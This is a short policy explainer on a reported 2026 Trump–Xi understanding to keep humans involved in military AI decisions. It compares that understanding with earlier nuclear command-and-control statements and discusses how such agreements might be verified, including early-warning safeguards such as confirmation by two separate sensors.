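President Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed human involvement in military AI decisions when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced their understanding on television the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The American and Chinese accounts of it differ, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) shows.

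| | What the statement covers | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Human control |
| UN General Assembly, 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Human control and oversight |
| Trump and Xi, 2026, according to Bessent | Military decisions that involve AI | Human involvement, and no autonomy for "major military actions" |
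| Xi, 2026, according to the Chinese state agency Xinhua | AI in general | Human control |

Bessent's version covers far more decisions than the 2024 agreement, but "involved" is weaker than "control". What counts as a major military action is also unclear. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

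On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised to discuss reducing nuclear risks but set no date. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply.

Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that governments find it easy to disavow an algorithm that launches weapons by itself, but have not yet formally committed to renouncing one. It still gives reasons for some optimism about agreements on AI and nuclear weapons. AI changes quickly, but armed forces adopt it slowly, so an agreement made now could stay relevant for years. Many AI standards and tests are also already partly public, which makes them easier to write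 into an agreement than the details of a secret weapons programme.

Verification would remain difficult. An inspector can count missile silos, but a country could change its warning software within hours of a visit. Governments could start with rules that protect the country adopting them even without inspection. One such rule would forbid officers to report an attack as confirmed until two kinds of sensor had detected it through separate software. Another would require the report to show the leader how often similar alarms had been false.
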